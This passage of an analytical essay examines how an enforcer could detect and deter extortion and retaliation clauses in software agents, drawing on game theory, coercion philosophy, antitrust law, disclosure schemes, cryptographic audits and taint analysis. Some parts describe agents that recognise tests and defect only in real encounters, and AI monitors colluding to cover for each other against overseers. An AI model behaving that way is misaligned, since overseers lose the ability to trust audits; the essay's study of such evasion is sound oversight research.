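A can extract the concession without striking after every refusal. If A strikes with probability p after a refusal, B loses an average of 5p by refusing and 3 by conceding, so B does better by conceding whenever p is above 0.6. A clause under which A leaves three refusals in ten unpunished still extracts the full 3.

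Now suppose that A has something worth 3 and B can take it. If B refrains, both get 0. If B takes it, A gets −3 and B gets 3. If A then strikes, at the same costs as before, A gets −4 and B gets −2. The two games line up as follows:

| | Demand game | Deterrence game |
|---|---|---|
| **B does what A wants** | 3, −3 (B concedes) | 0, 0 (B refrains) |
| **B doesn't, and A lets it go** | 0, 0 (B refuses) | −3, 3 (B takes) |
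| **B doesn't, and A strikes** | −1, −5 | −4, −2 |

The demand game is the deterrence game with 3 added to each of A's payoffs and 3 subtracted from each of B's. Adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change which outcomes that player prefers, or by how much, so the two games have the same equilibria. Ramírez and colleagues use this fact when they note that charging a player a fixed fee in every outcome doesn't change the equilibria.

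An auditor can't tell the games apart from the code either. In both, A's policy is "if B does this, strike", and the program runs the same way whether the programmer named B's action "refuse" or "take". When the clause works, both games also end the same way, with A getting the 3 and nobody striking.

An observer can't tell the two apart by checking whether B hands something over, as it does in the demand game but not in the deterrence game. This shows only who held the 3 beforehand, and the holder may have no right to keep it. A debtor who repays a loan hands something over without being extorted, and a squatter who stays put is keeping property that belongs to someone else. Often nothing changes hands. If one seller threatens another with negative ads unless it leaves the local market, whether leaving is a concession depends on who had a right to sell there.

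The auditor therefore needs a baseline. If it is 0 for both agents in both games, "strike" is a retaliation clause in each, since it leaves B below the baseline, at −5 in one and −2 in the other. When B complies in the demand game, B falls to −3 and A rises to 3, so the clause is extortion. In the deterrence game, compliance leaves both at 0, and the clause only prevents B from taking from A, which would push A to −3.

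A different baseline can reverse the verdict. If B owes A the 3, the baseline in the demand game is 3 for A and −3 for B. B's refusal then amounts to keeping A's money, so the same clause is deterrence, and the measured harm drops from 5 to 2.

*Extortion and trade negotiations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives conditions for extortion that depend on the baseline in the same way. The extorter must do best when the victim surrenders and must lose by carrying out the threat. The victim must end up worse off than at the baseline, whether they surrender or resist and have the threat carried out. The demand game meets all these conditions if the baseline is that B refuses and A does nothing.

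In the deterrence game, whether A's clause counts as extortion depends on the default. If the default is what would happen without the threat, then B takes the 3 by default, and A's defence of its own property meets every condition for extortion. If the default is that each agent keeps what it has, B loses nothing by refraining, and the clause isn't extortion.

Game theorists don't always distinguish extortion from deterrence. Harrenstein and colleagues use "extortion" for any set of commitments in which each player's commitment is the best available to them given the earlier ones. That definition covers a deterrent policy such as "strike if B takes" as well as an extortionate one such as "strike if B refuses".

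The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes attempts to define coercion without a baseline, but they don't separate the two games. Joel Feinberg's account depends on how much pressure the target feels, and in both games B's payoff is 2 lower if it defies A than if it complies. Grant Lamond holds that the distinctive wrong is proposing to do something because the other person doesn't want it, and A would strike for that reason in both games. Mitchell Berman holds that a threat is wrong if carrying it out would be wrong. Applying that here requires first knowing whether B had taken something that belonged to A, so it still needs a baseline.

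### Choosing a baseline

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, who compared a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If this means the course of events one would predict, an auditor could estimate it from records of past behavior. But Nozick saw that this baseline can classify a threat as an offer. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The slave expects a beating, so the proposal counts as an offer, although it is clearly a threat. An agent could exploit this by attacking others regularly and then demanding something in return for stopping.

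One test is to ask what the threatener would have done if it had thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggested this and noted a weakness: agents would gain by making themselves sadistic, so that their threats looked like offers. The commenter proposed applying the same test to the earlier choice to become sadistic. For software, that would mean auditing how developers built and trained the agent as well as what it does now.

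Comparing a proposal with the expected course of events can also misclassify an ordinary price increase as a threat. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than they expected to be, but the merchant has only made a poorer offer.

On Nozick's other reading, the baseline is what morally ought to happen. Nobody ought to beat the slave, so the proposal is a threat. But people disagree about what ought to happen. In the Cuban missile crisis, as *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes it, the Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles in allied territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. An auditor has no special ability to settle such disputes.

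Kiener's *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also reports circularity among the objections to moral accounts. If a proposal has to be wrong to count as coercion, calling it coercion can't explain why it is wrong. This matters less to an enforcer, who needs to sort clauses but doesn't need to explain why any of them is wrong.

When the two readings differ, Nozick used the one the recipient of the proposal prefers. Michael Gorr used the recipient's preferences in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so any proposal to fire a worker who shirks would count as a coercive threat.

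Legal entitlement is easier to audit because the law is written down. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book draws on US case law, holds that a proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which he often takes to mean violating their rights. The main difficulty is blackmail with lawful acts. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial, but reporting a crime violates nobody's rights. Some theorists answer that a lawful act becomes illegitimate when someone ties it to an unrelated demand, and an enforcer could write that into the rule.

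Entitlements can also be unjust or incomplete. The law often protected the slave owner, and it may not cover a dispute between two software agents over shared computing time. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that some defenders of a moral baseline would count overall welfare as well as prior rights. Counting welfare could correct a bad entitlement, but the auditor would have to estimate everyone's welfare instead of looking up a rule.

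The last candidate baseline is no interaction, meaning what B would have if A weren't there. Frankfurt's proposal, the "subtraction baseline", is close to this. It works well for the two games, since without A, B would keep its 3 in the demand game and have nothing to take in the deterrence game. The merchant who raises prices also makes no threat under this baseline, because without the merchant there would be no goods at any price.

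A baseline that removes A only from today onwards works less well when earlier dealings matter. Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a job at very low pay while preventing anyone there from building a boat. The job is better than no job, so Zimmerman raises the baseline by also removing the employer's earlier interference. For debts, the baseline has to be lowered instead. If A lent B 3 last week and the auditor removes A only from today onwards, B keeps the money in the baseline, and A's demand for repayment looks like extortion.

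Rescue cases are harder still for the no-interaction baseline. Another commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* describes a passer-by who will pull a drowning child from a pond only for $1,000. Without the passer-by the child would drown, so under this baseline the proposal counts as an offer, which few people would accept. A defender of the baseline can reply that the passer-by has a duty to help, but that duty has to come from law or morality rather than from the baseline.

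For an enforcer, the most workable baseline is probably a published list of entitlements, which can include debts, ownership and any duties to help, with no interaction as the baseline for anything the list doesn't cover. Agents can check the list before they write their policies, and a threatener can't change it by behaving badly for long enough. The list can also vary between markets. Wertheimer accepted different baselines depending on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

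*Extortion and trade negotiations* offers some support for fixing the baseline in advance. It argues that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people adjust once they know it. This supports predictability more than fairness, since the choice of baseline in the two games decides which agent is entitled to the 3.

### Forbidding all dependence

An enforcer could try to avoid baselines by forbidding policies from responding to refusals at all. Computer security has a precise version of this idea called non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains that one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. Non-interference was used to specify, for instance, that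 the actions of users with secret clearance must not affect what users without clearance can observe.

The formal test runs the system on a sequence of actions, then on the same sequence with the forbidden source's actions deleted. The system passes if, for every sequence, the observer sees the same output after both runs. For retaliation, the deleted actions are B's refusals and the output is how A treats B. "Never strike" passes, but "strike if refused" fails because A strikes only when the refusals are left in.

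This comparison can expose a threat that nobody has carried out. Many requirements on software are safety properties, which rule out some undesirable behavior such as striking. An extorter whose victims always pay satisfies such a requirement because it never strikes. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* explains that outlawing certain behaviors can't capture security properties. Non-interference also covers indirect triggers. If A strikes any agent whose account balance hasn't fallen by 3, its code doesn't contain the word "refuse", but software that tests for dependence could still detect that the strike depends on refusal.

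If the rule forbids only dependence on B's refusals, A can evade it with the policy "strike unless B has conceded". Deleting a refusal from the record doesn't change A's action, because A strikes either way, so the policy passes. DupocBot has the same structure, since it also punishes by default. To close the loophole, the enforcer has to forbid dependence on B's concessions as well. But this would also forbid ordinary sales, because a seller who ships goods only after receiving payment depends on a concession.

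The rule also forbids self-defence. A can phrase "don't take my property" as a demand, and taking the property then counts as refusing it. The demand game and the deterrence game are equivalent, so a rule that ignores the baseline must treat them alike.

Rushby analyses a less drastic version, in which one part of a system may influence another only through an approved channel. In an encryption device, messages may pass from the private side to the public network only through the encryption unit, while their address headers take a separate bypass. An enforcer could similarly let a refusal affect A's conduct only through a payment contract or an arbitrator's ruling. The auditor would then check that no other path exists, which doesn't require a baseline. But Rushby notes that, for the encryption device, specifying what the approved components must do is a separate problem. Here, the arbitrator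 would still need a baseline to decide who was entitled to what.

### Forbidding harm below the baseline

A rule that is sensitive to harm lets a policy respond to other agents, but forbids it from pushing an agent below its baseline for refusing to give up something the baseline lets it keep. With published entitlements, and no interaction as the fallback, this rule and the strict one compare as follows:

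| Clause | Strict rule | Harm-sensitive rule |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 3 and strikes if B refuses | Forbids | Forbids |
| A stops trading with B unless B accepts a new price | Forbids | Allows, even if B has no other supplier |
| Customers boycott B until it changes its conduct | Forbids | Allows, whatever change they want |
| A strikes B for taking A's property | Forbids | Allows |
| The enforcer fines B for extortion | Forbids | Allows |

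The harm-sensitive rule allows A to stop trading with B because this leaves B no worse off than if A didn't exist. This is right for most trade but troubling when B depends on A for something essential. Joan McGregor argues that a stronger party can coerce a weaker one in a market if the weaker party has no alternative, the stronger party can influence whether the weaker one suffers some serious harm, and the stronger party takes advantage of this. An enforcer who agreed could add continued supply to the list of entitlements, but this would limit when a supplier may stop trading.

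Boycotts raise a similar problem. *Extortion and trade negotiations* observes that many boycotts of the civil rights movement would count as extortion under some defaults. They don't if the default is no interaction, since nobody owes a business their custom. But that default also allows a group of suppliers to refuse to deal with a shop until it stops offering discounts. The two clauses have the same form, so the rule could forbid one and allow the other only if it included a more specific entitlement, such as a shop's right to set its own prices.

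How much harm the rule should allow in self-defence is still an open question. Without a cap, the rule would let A destroy B for taking something worth 3. A cap would prevent that and also limit extortion. Suppose A can choose how much harm, h, its strike does to B. In the deterrence game, B gets 3 − h if it takes A's property and A strikes, so any h above 3 deters it. With h = 3.5, B would end up only 0.5 below its baseline. In the demand game, B gets −h if it refuses, so to extract 3, A has to threaten to push B at least 3 below its baseline.

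If the enforcer capped harm at 0.5 below the baseline, A could still protect its property but could extort at most 0.5, because B would rather accept the harm than pay more.

The cap works less well when A can miss a theft. If A notices only half of thefts, B gains an average of 3 − h/2 by taking, so A needs h above 6 to deter it. B would then end up more than 3 below its baseline whenever A caught it, far beyond the cap. This is less of a problem when agents can read each other's code, because A can often see in advance that B would take its property.

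Some agents also punish on behalf of others. Glass defines an exploiter as a strategy that takes from another strategy that shares with it. Chivalry, a strategy in Glass's dictator game, fits this definition because it takes from Conditional cooperator, which shares with it. But Chivalry does this only because Conditional cooperator takes from Generous. A rule based only on how two agents treat each other would therefore misclassify protecting a third agent as exploitation, and a rule that allowed only self-defence would forbid it.

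The enforcer also punishes on behalf of others, and its penalties meet all three conditions for a retaliation clause because a fine depends on what an agent does, leaves the agent worse off, and is meant to change its choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant justifies such penalties by arguing that the state may use coercion to hinder those who would hinder other people's freedom. In terms of baselines, no agent is entitled to extort, so a fine for extortion takes away nothing that the agent was entitled to keep by refusing to comply.

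But the cap on harm can't apply to the enforcer. If A extorts 3 and audits catch only one extortion clause in ten, the fine has to exceed 30 for extortion to leave A worse off on average. The published list would therefore need to state the fines and the offences they punish, so that agents can tell an authorised penalty from a demand by an enforcer abusing its position.

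## What an enforcer can require agents to disclose

An auditor must obtain an agent's policy before comparing it with a list of entitlements. A disclosure rule determines what agents must provide, who may see it, and what happens to an agent that refuses. The most developed proposal for such a rule comes from antitrust law, where the policies set prices.

### Reading a strategy from its code

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion by the strategies firms use instead of the prices they charge. Firms collude when their strategies reward a rival for keeping prices above the competitive level and punish it for cutting them. High prices alone don't qualify, since firms could also get them by lobbying the government for a price floor. In Harrington's example, two firms repeatedly choose between a low and a high price and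 earn these profits, with Firm I's first:

| | Firm II prices low | Firm II prices high |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm I prices low** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **Firm I prices high** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so in a single round both firms price low. Over many rounds, each firm can follow the rule "price high as long as both firms always have, and otherwise price low". A firm that undercuts its rival then gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. If the punishment lasted only one round, the loss would just cancel the gain, so an auditor has to work out whether there is a punishment and how long it lasts.

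US antitrust law doesn't prohibit such strategies in themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 covers agreements between firms, and courts rarely find an agreement without evidence that the firms communicated. Harrington attributes this to a problem of proof. Suppose two petrol stations regularly raise their prices together. Both may be passing on a rise in the wholesale price, or one may be inviting the other to collude and planning to cut its price if the other declines. Nobody can see the managers' strategies, which would distinguish the two cases, so courts prohibit the communication that sets up a scheme rather than the scheme itself. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, also saw no workable remedy, because a court can hardly order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

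Software removes the first obstacle, because its code contains the pricing rule. Harrington therefore proposes a per se prohibition (an outright ban, without weighing harms and benefits case by case) on pricing algorithms with certain properties. He would admit evidence from an expert who reads the code, or who feeds data into the program and watches how its prices respond. The ban would also cover managers who independently buy learning software and never find out that it has learned to punish rivals. Harrington argues that these managers escape existing law because they never agreed to anything. Under the ban, they could have their software test itself regularly for the prohibited properties.

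Harrington doesn't list those properties, but he proposes a way to find them. Researchers would let learning algorithms compete in simulated markets and look for properties the algorithms share when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then ban those properties and rerun the simulations to see whether high prices become rarer. A good ban has a high likelihood ratio, which is the chance of condemning an algorithm that colludes divided by the chance of condemning one that competes. Harrington expects high ratios to be achievable because the legitimate benefits of pricing software, such as estimating demand and reacting quickly to the market, don't depend on influencing what rivals charge. In the 2018 draft of the article, however, he called the practicality of the approach an open question.

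An enforcer against extortion could adopt Harrington's rules of evidence but not his definition. In the example, a colluding firm punishes its rival by returning to competitive prices, and no firm is entitled to have its rival charge more than the competitive price. The harm-sensitive rule would therefore allow the punishment, even though customers pay higher prices because of the collusion. But collusion and extortion both rely on a punishment that depends on what another agent does, so an auditor would look for both in the same parts of the code.

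### What to hand over

Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected in 2017 to treating software differently from people. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and asking whether Bob would be breaking the law. Similarly, no court would ban binoculars if two petrol station owners bought them to watch each other's signs.

In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Georgetown Law Technology Review, 2026), Sethi replies that binoculars only show a firm its rival's prices, which the firm may use to compete or to collude. An algorithm also contains the rule for responding to those prices. A court can order a firm to remove that rule without setting any prices itself, which also answers Breyer's worry about remedies.

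Sethi accepts Harrington's two kinds of evidence but disagrees about which law to use. Harrington would rely on the FTC Act's ban on "unfair methods of competition", while Sethi argues that the Sherman Act already applies, because adopting a collusive algorithm is an avoidable act that courts can treat as evidence of an agreement. The courts have not accepted this argument. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competitors don't form an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

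The harder problem is deciding which rules to ban. Sethi's example of a clear violation is an algorithm that always charges 0.998 times its rival's price, because it raises its price when the rival does and immediately cuts it when the rival does. But a shop that always charges 0.2% less than the shop next door may simply be competing. Harrington is more cautious. He would ban any dependence on a rival's past prices in his two-price example, but he explicitly doesn't suggest this for real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* nevertheless describes his proposal as a ban on giving algorithms information such as their rivals' actions. The computer scientist Aaron Roth, who has studied whether requiring algorithms that can't make threats would guarantee fair prices, told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out" (*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*,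 2025).

Some researchers would require agents to disclose less than their code. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test on the data that a pricing algorithm collects, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops it into a test that every seller's algorithm would have to pass. Market data would be poor evidence of extortion, though, because if a threat always works, the data contain no punishments.

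An enforcer could also require a list of everything a policy can observe, which would reveal much less than its code. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that whether pricing algorithms collude depends strongly on the information they use to set prices, which supports requiring such a list. An agent can't punish a refusal that it can't observe, either directly or through something like an account balance. But most agents that trade will be able to observe refusals, so the list would clear only a few of them.

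An auditor needs the agent's code and everything else that determines what the code does, including any programs it calls, the limits it sets on those programs' searches, and its records of past encounters. If the policy is written in prose, the auditor also needs the language model that interprets it. Harrington distinguishes an agent's pricing rule from the learning algorithm that revises the rule. An auditor who received only the pricing rule would know how the agent behaves today but not how its behavior might change.

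### Everyone, or the auditor alone

The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require anyone who uses or distributes a pricing algorithm to submit a written report on it within 30 days of a written request from the Attorney General or the FTC. According to a press release from Senator Klobuchar's office, *Klobuchar, Colleagues Introduce Antitrust Legislation to Take on Algorithmic Price Fixing*, companies would also have to disclose that they use algorithms to set prices, and enforcers could audit the algorithms when they suspect harm to consumers. PolicySoup's *S. 232 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. A written report can omit part of an algorithm's decision procedure, so an auditor looking for threats would also want the code and a way to run it.

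Public disclosure, unlike disclosure to the auditor alone, would let likely victims search for threats against themselves and let outside researchers check the auditor's work. But it would also give agents the information they need to coordinate.

Sethi describes how US airlines coordinated fare increases through a shared database that rivals, travel agents and passengers could all read. An airline would announce a higher fare for a future date, then keep postponing it until its rivals had announced the same increase. The airlines also used fare codes to link their proposals on different routes, in a way that rivals could interpret but passengers couldn't. Under a 1994 settlement with the government, they had to stop announcing increases in advance, except as part of widely advertised sales.

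Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2016) finds a similar danger in software. In the model, firms commit to pricing algorithms in the short run, but over time they can revise them and may learn their rivals' algorithms. For some ranges of the model's parameters, the firms inevitably end up colluding.

### When agents know only part of each other's policies

Even if only the auditor reads the code, agents will know something about one another. They may know which company built another agent or be able to send it questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this condition, called partial transparency, by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. A fixed rule, which a designer or enforcer could choose, determines the belief based on the program the opponent actually submitted.

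Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always switch to a program that takes whatever action the player wants without changing the opponent's belief. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises, program equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is then mutual defection.

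To see why, take any program equilibrium and suppose Row could get more by taking a different action against Column's. Row can switch to a program that takes the better action and looks the same to Column. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it takes the same action, and Row gains. But nobody can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so Row must already be taking its best action. The same holds for Column, so their actions are a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium outcome of the program game, however much the programs reveal.

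In a black-box test, Column learns only how Row's program behaves on a set of test inputs. If a program can distinguish tests from real encounters, Row can submit one that passes every test and defects in a real encounter.

Undetectable deviations can also defeat extortion. In the attack game, the target could submit a program that looks to the attacker's program as if it pays, but keeps the money. This protects the target only if the attacker has to act before it knows whether the money has arrived. If the attacker can wait to find out, it doesn't need to know the target's policy, and the extortion depends on whether the target can verify the threat.

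Duclaux and colleagues also tested partial transparency, using the eight programs from their Prisoner's Dilemma study. They measure transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions, so a signal with a transparency of 0.48 removes 1.44 bits on average.

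Each program computes what it would do against every possible opponent. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, a threshold called its caution. Suppose a program assigns probability 0.85 to its opponent being DupocBot and 0.15 to its being DefectBot, and would cooperate only with DupocBot. It cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9.

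The researchers tried two kinds of signal. With one, a program has more trouble telling two opponents apart the more alike they behave, and with the other, the more alike their code is. This table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution | Signals based on behavior | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
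| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With caution 0.8 and signals based on behavior, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation is also possible at 0.48. In simulations where successful programs spread, no population reaches full cooperation at 0.47, and every population does at 0.48. With caution 1, programs cooperate only under certainty, so full cooperation requires full transparency.

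An enforcer couldn't treat 0.48 as a safe limit, because the figures come from eight simple programs and assume one answer to the open question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, full cooperation is also possible at some lower levels of transparency when caution is high, so there is no single threshold. The eight programs also make poor use of their signals. In these experiments, a program always assigns the highest probability to its actual opponent, so a program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would identify its opponent at any transparency above 0.

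Duclaux and colleagues think this cooperation could be dangerous. Developers sometimes have AI agents check one another's work, and two agents might both prefer that neither reports the other, although each is tempted to report. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperating" means covering for each other. An enforcer who publishes every policy to expose threats could therefore also help agents collude against their overseers. Keeping policies secret from other agents makes such collusion harder, but it also removes what DupocBot and similar programs need to cooperate honestly. Agents that want to coordinate can also show each other their code unless the enforcer forbids it, so the auditor's discretion alone is not enough to keep policies secret.

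### Agents that choose whom to tell

An agent can also make disclosure conditional. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can examine the other side's commitments before deciding whether to reveal their private information.

In the main example, two countries dispute a territory. The first offers a split, and the second accepts it or goes to war. The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, but the army is strong, war breaks out, even though both countries would do better to agree on a split and avoid the damage of fighting.

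The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. The first country wouldn't risk a sneak attack without knowing this, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection, it would know where to strike, so the second country refuses the inspection even though it could have prevented the war.

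Conditional disclosure solves this problem. The second country can commit to revealing its information only if the first country's commitment rules out exploiting that information. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem showing that such commitments can sustain any feasible payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could secure while the others punish it and withhold their private information. These include all the efficient ones, where no player could do better without another doing worse.

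DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend FairBot to give a program that works this way. It simulates the other programs to check that they disclose their information and cooperate. With a small probability e, it discloses or cooperates without checking, so that the simulations end. This makes the program slightly exploitable. An agent can gain at most u((1 − e)⁻² − 1) by deviating, where u is the highest payoff available to anyone in the game. When e is 0.01, this is about 2% of u.

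An agent's rule for deciding what to reveal is part of the policy an auditor examines. Under the folk theorem, the other agents may punish an agent for keeping its information private, so an agent can use a retaliation clause to demand information as well as money. Whether such a demand is extortion depends on whether the enforcer's list entitles agents to keep secrets. An agent could also use conditional disclosure to show a threat only to its victim, so an enforcer that relied on voluntary disclosure would miss some of the worst clauses.

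### Inspecting code without revealing it

Honest agents may also have good reasons to withhold their code. It may contain trade secrets, and an attacker who reads it can look for inputs that make the agent misbehave. It can also reveal private information that matters in bargaining. If a buyer's code includes the highest price it will pay, a seller who reads the code can ask for that amount. Disclosing the code only to the auditor reduces these risks, but the auditor then holds a large collection of valuable code that others may try to steal.

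DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code that governs an agent's strategy from the code that holds its private information. The agent could then disclose the rule "buy if the price is below my limit" and keep the limit secret. An auditor would still have to check what passes from the secret part to the public part, because if the secret part can send any signal, it can send one that triggers a strike after a refusal.

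Their second suggestion is a secure box, where copies of the agents can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only the results the agents have agreed to share, and if one of them tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. An enforcer could adapt this by placing its own checking program in the box and releasing only a list of findings.

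One way to build such a box is to use a secure enclave, a part of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read. The processor can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran inside the enclave. The agent's owner can then confirm that the enclave ran only the agreed checking program, and the auditor can confirm that the owner didn't tamper with the result. Both have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

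Cryptography can remove the need for that trust. In secure multi-party computation, which DiGiovanni and Clifton also mention, several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. The owner could supply the policy and the auditor the tests, without the auditor seeing the code or the owner learning which situations the auditor tested.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An audit based on one could work as follows:

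1. The owner publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the policy. It reveals nothing about the code, but the owner can't find a different policy with the same fingerprint.
2. The auditor chooses a set of situations, such as 1,000 encounters in which another agent refuses a demand.
3. The owner runs the policy on all of them and produces a proof that the policy with that fingerprint never pushed the other agent below its baseline.
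4. The auditor checks the proof, which is much quicker than producing it.

The order of the first two steps matters because an owner who saw the tests first could write a policy just to pass them. Even in the right order, the proof covers only those 1,000 situations, and a policy that recognises tests can behave well in all of them. To cover every situation, the owner would need a general proof that the code contains no forbidden clause. That proof could also stay secret, but it is much harder to find. Producing a zero-knowledge proof also takes far more computing power than running the policy, so this method suits short programs better than large neural networks.

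### How large a fine has to be

Agents also need a reason to comply. Suppose that extortion brings in a concession worth 3, and that the enforcer has probability q of inspecting the agent and finding the clause. If the enforcer finds it, the agent has to give back the concession and pay a fine, F. Extortion then yields 3(1 − q) − qF on average, so it leaves the agent worse off if F is greater than 3(1 − q)/q.

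| Probability of detection | Fine must exceed | Fine plus returned concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 297 | 300 |

If the agent could keep the concession after detection, the fine alone would have to exceed the amount in the last column.

Large fines become a problem when the auditor makes mistakes. If the enforcer wrongly fines an honest agent with probability f, honesty costs fF on average, so the fine has to exceed 3(1 − q)/(q − f) to make extortion the worse choice. With q at 0.1 and f at 0.01, Harrington's likelihood ratio is 10, the fine has to exceed 30, and an honest agent loses about 0.3 on average. If f rises to 0.05, the ratio falls to 2, the fine has to exceed 54, and an honest agent loses about 2.7, nearly as much as the concession is worth. If auditors can't tell guilty policies from innocent ones much better than this, the enforcer would do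 better to improve the audit than to raise the fine.

Fines influence owners, but a learning program responds to them only if its developers include them in its training reward. For pricing algorithms, Sethi proposes lowering the training reward for strategies that resemble reward and punishment, to reflect the expected penalty. With q at 0.1 and a fine of 30, the expected penalty is 3, so an extortionate strategy that earns 2.7 would score −0.3, and training would steer the program away from it. The developers would need a reliable way to recognise such strategies, or the program could learn to extort in ways that escape the penalty.

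### Agents that cannot pay or refuse inspection

An agent that owns 10 can't pay a fine of 297. If an agent can pay at most W, a fine of W deters it only when the probability of detection, q, is above 3/(3 + W). With W at 10, the enforcer must detect at least 23% of extortion. An agent that owns nothing gains from extortion whenever q is below 1. Scale makes deterrence harder, because an owner can run the same policy against 1,000 targets and collect 3,000. If a single detection covers all of them, the fine at q = 0.1 must exceed 27,000.

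One solution is to require each agent to post a deposit before it operates, and to keep the deposit if the enforcer finds a forbidden clause. The deposit has to be as large as the fine, so it could shut out small, honest agents. Alternatively, the enforcer could make owners liable for their agents, but an owner could then set up a company with no assets to run the agent. The enforcer could also exclude offenders from the market, which deters an agent if its future trade is worth more than the required fine. Exclusion only works if each agent's registration identifies a person or company, since a banned program could otherwise return under a new name.

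An agent must also lose more by refusing an inspection than by failing one. Suppose the enforcer inspects one agent in ten and inspections always detect forbidden clauses. An extorter that submits to inspection loses its concession of 3 and pays a fine of at least 27. If it could refuse and keep the concession, the penalty for refusing would have to exceed 30.

The enforcer might instead treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. DiGiovanni and Clifton review economic research on why this can work. If agents can prove what they know without losing anything by it, those with the best news will do so. Those that remain silent then look worse on average, which gives the best of them a reason to disclose too, and this repeats until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. But the argument can fail when agents lose something by disclosing, or when others aren't sure that an agent is able to prove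 anything. An honest agent with valuable trade secrets might then refuse as well. Refusal is therefore much stronger evidence of guilt if the enforcer offers an inspection that is easy to undergo and keeps the code secret.

The enforcer's published list must include the duty to submit to inspection and the penalty for refusing, as well as the fines for extortion. The enforcer can also pressure agents outside its jurisdiction to accept inspection by forbidding registered agents to trade with uninspected ones. This works on agents that need to trade, but not on an agent that only wants to threaten an attack.

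## Checking written policies for retaliation clauses

An auditor with a policy's full code can trace it, run it, explore all its states, prove statements about it, or have a language model read it. Any of these methods can find the clause in a program as simple as "strike if refused", where A demands 3 from B:

```
reply = demand(3)
refused = (reply != "pay")
if refused:
    strike()
```

On longer programs the methods fail in different ways, so an auditor would probably combine several.

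### Tracing information to a harmful action

Taint analysis follows a piece of information through a program to see what it affects. The auditor first makes two lists. One contains everything that carries information about the other agent, such as its messages, payments and code, and the other contains the actions that could harm it. A tool then marks ("taints") the data on the first list and follows it:

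1. `reply` comes from B, so the tool marks it.
2. The program computes `refused` from `reply`, so the tool marks `refused` too.
3. The "if" line tests `refused`, so the tool marks everything that happens only when the test succeeds, including `strike()`.

The tool outputs a path from `reply` through `refused` to `strike()`, which the auditor can check by hand. It doesn't run the program, so it can find a clause that would trigger only in very rare situations.

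Taint analysis can find a path from information about B to the strike, but it can't determine whether B was entitled to refuse. It reports the same path for a program that strikes only thieves. It may also report a path for a program that has separate `strike()` calls for agents that refuse and agents that pay, even though B can't avoid the harm and the program therefore has no retaliation clause. Of the eight programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma study by Duclaux and colleagues, it would flag all but CooperateBot and DefectBot.

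Finding no path is more informative, because a policy without one can't retaliate if both lists are complete and the tool follows every route. But the lists are hard to complete. If the auditor didn't list payments to third parties as harmful, the tool will miss an extorter that punishes a shop by paying its supplier to sell elsewhere. The tool can also miss a route when information leaves the program and comes back, for instance through a file that another program rewrites.

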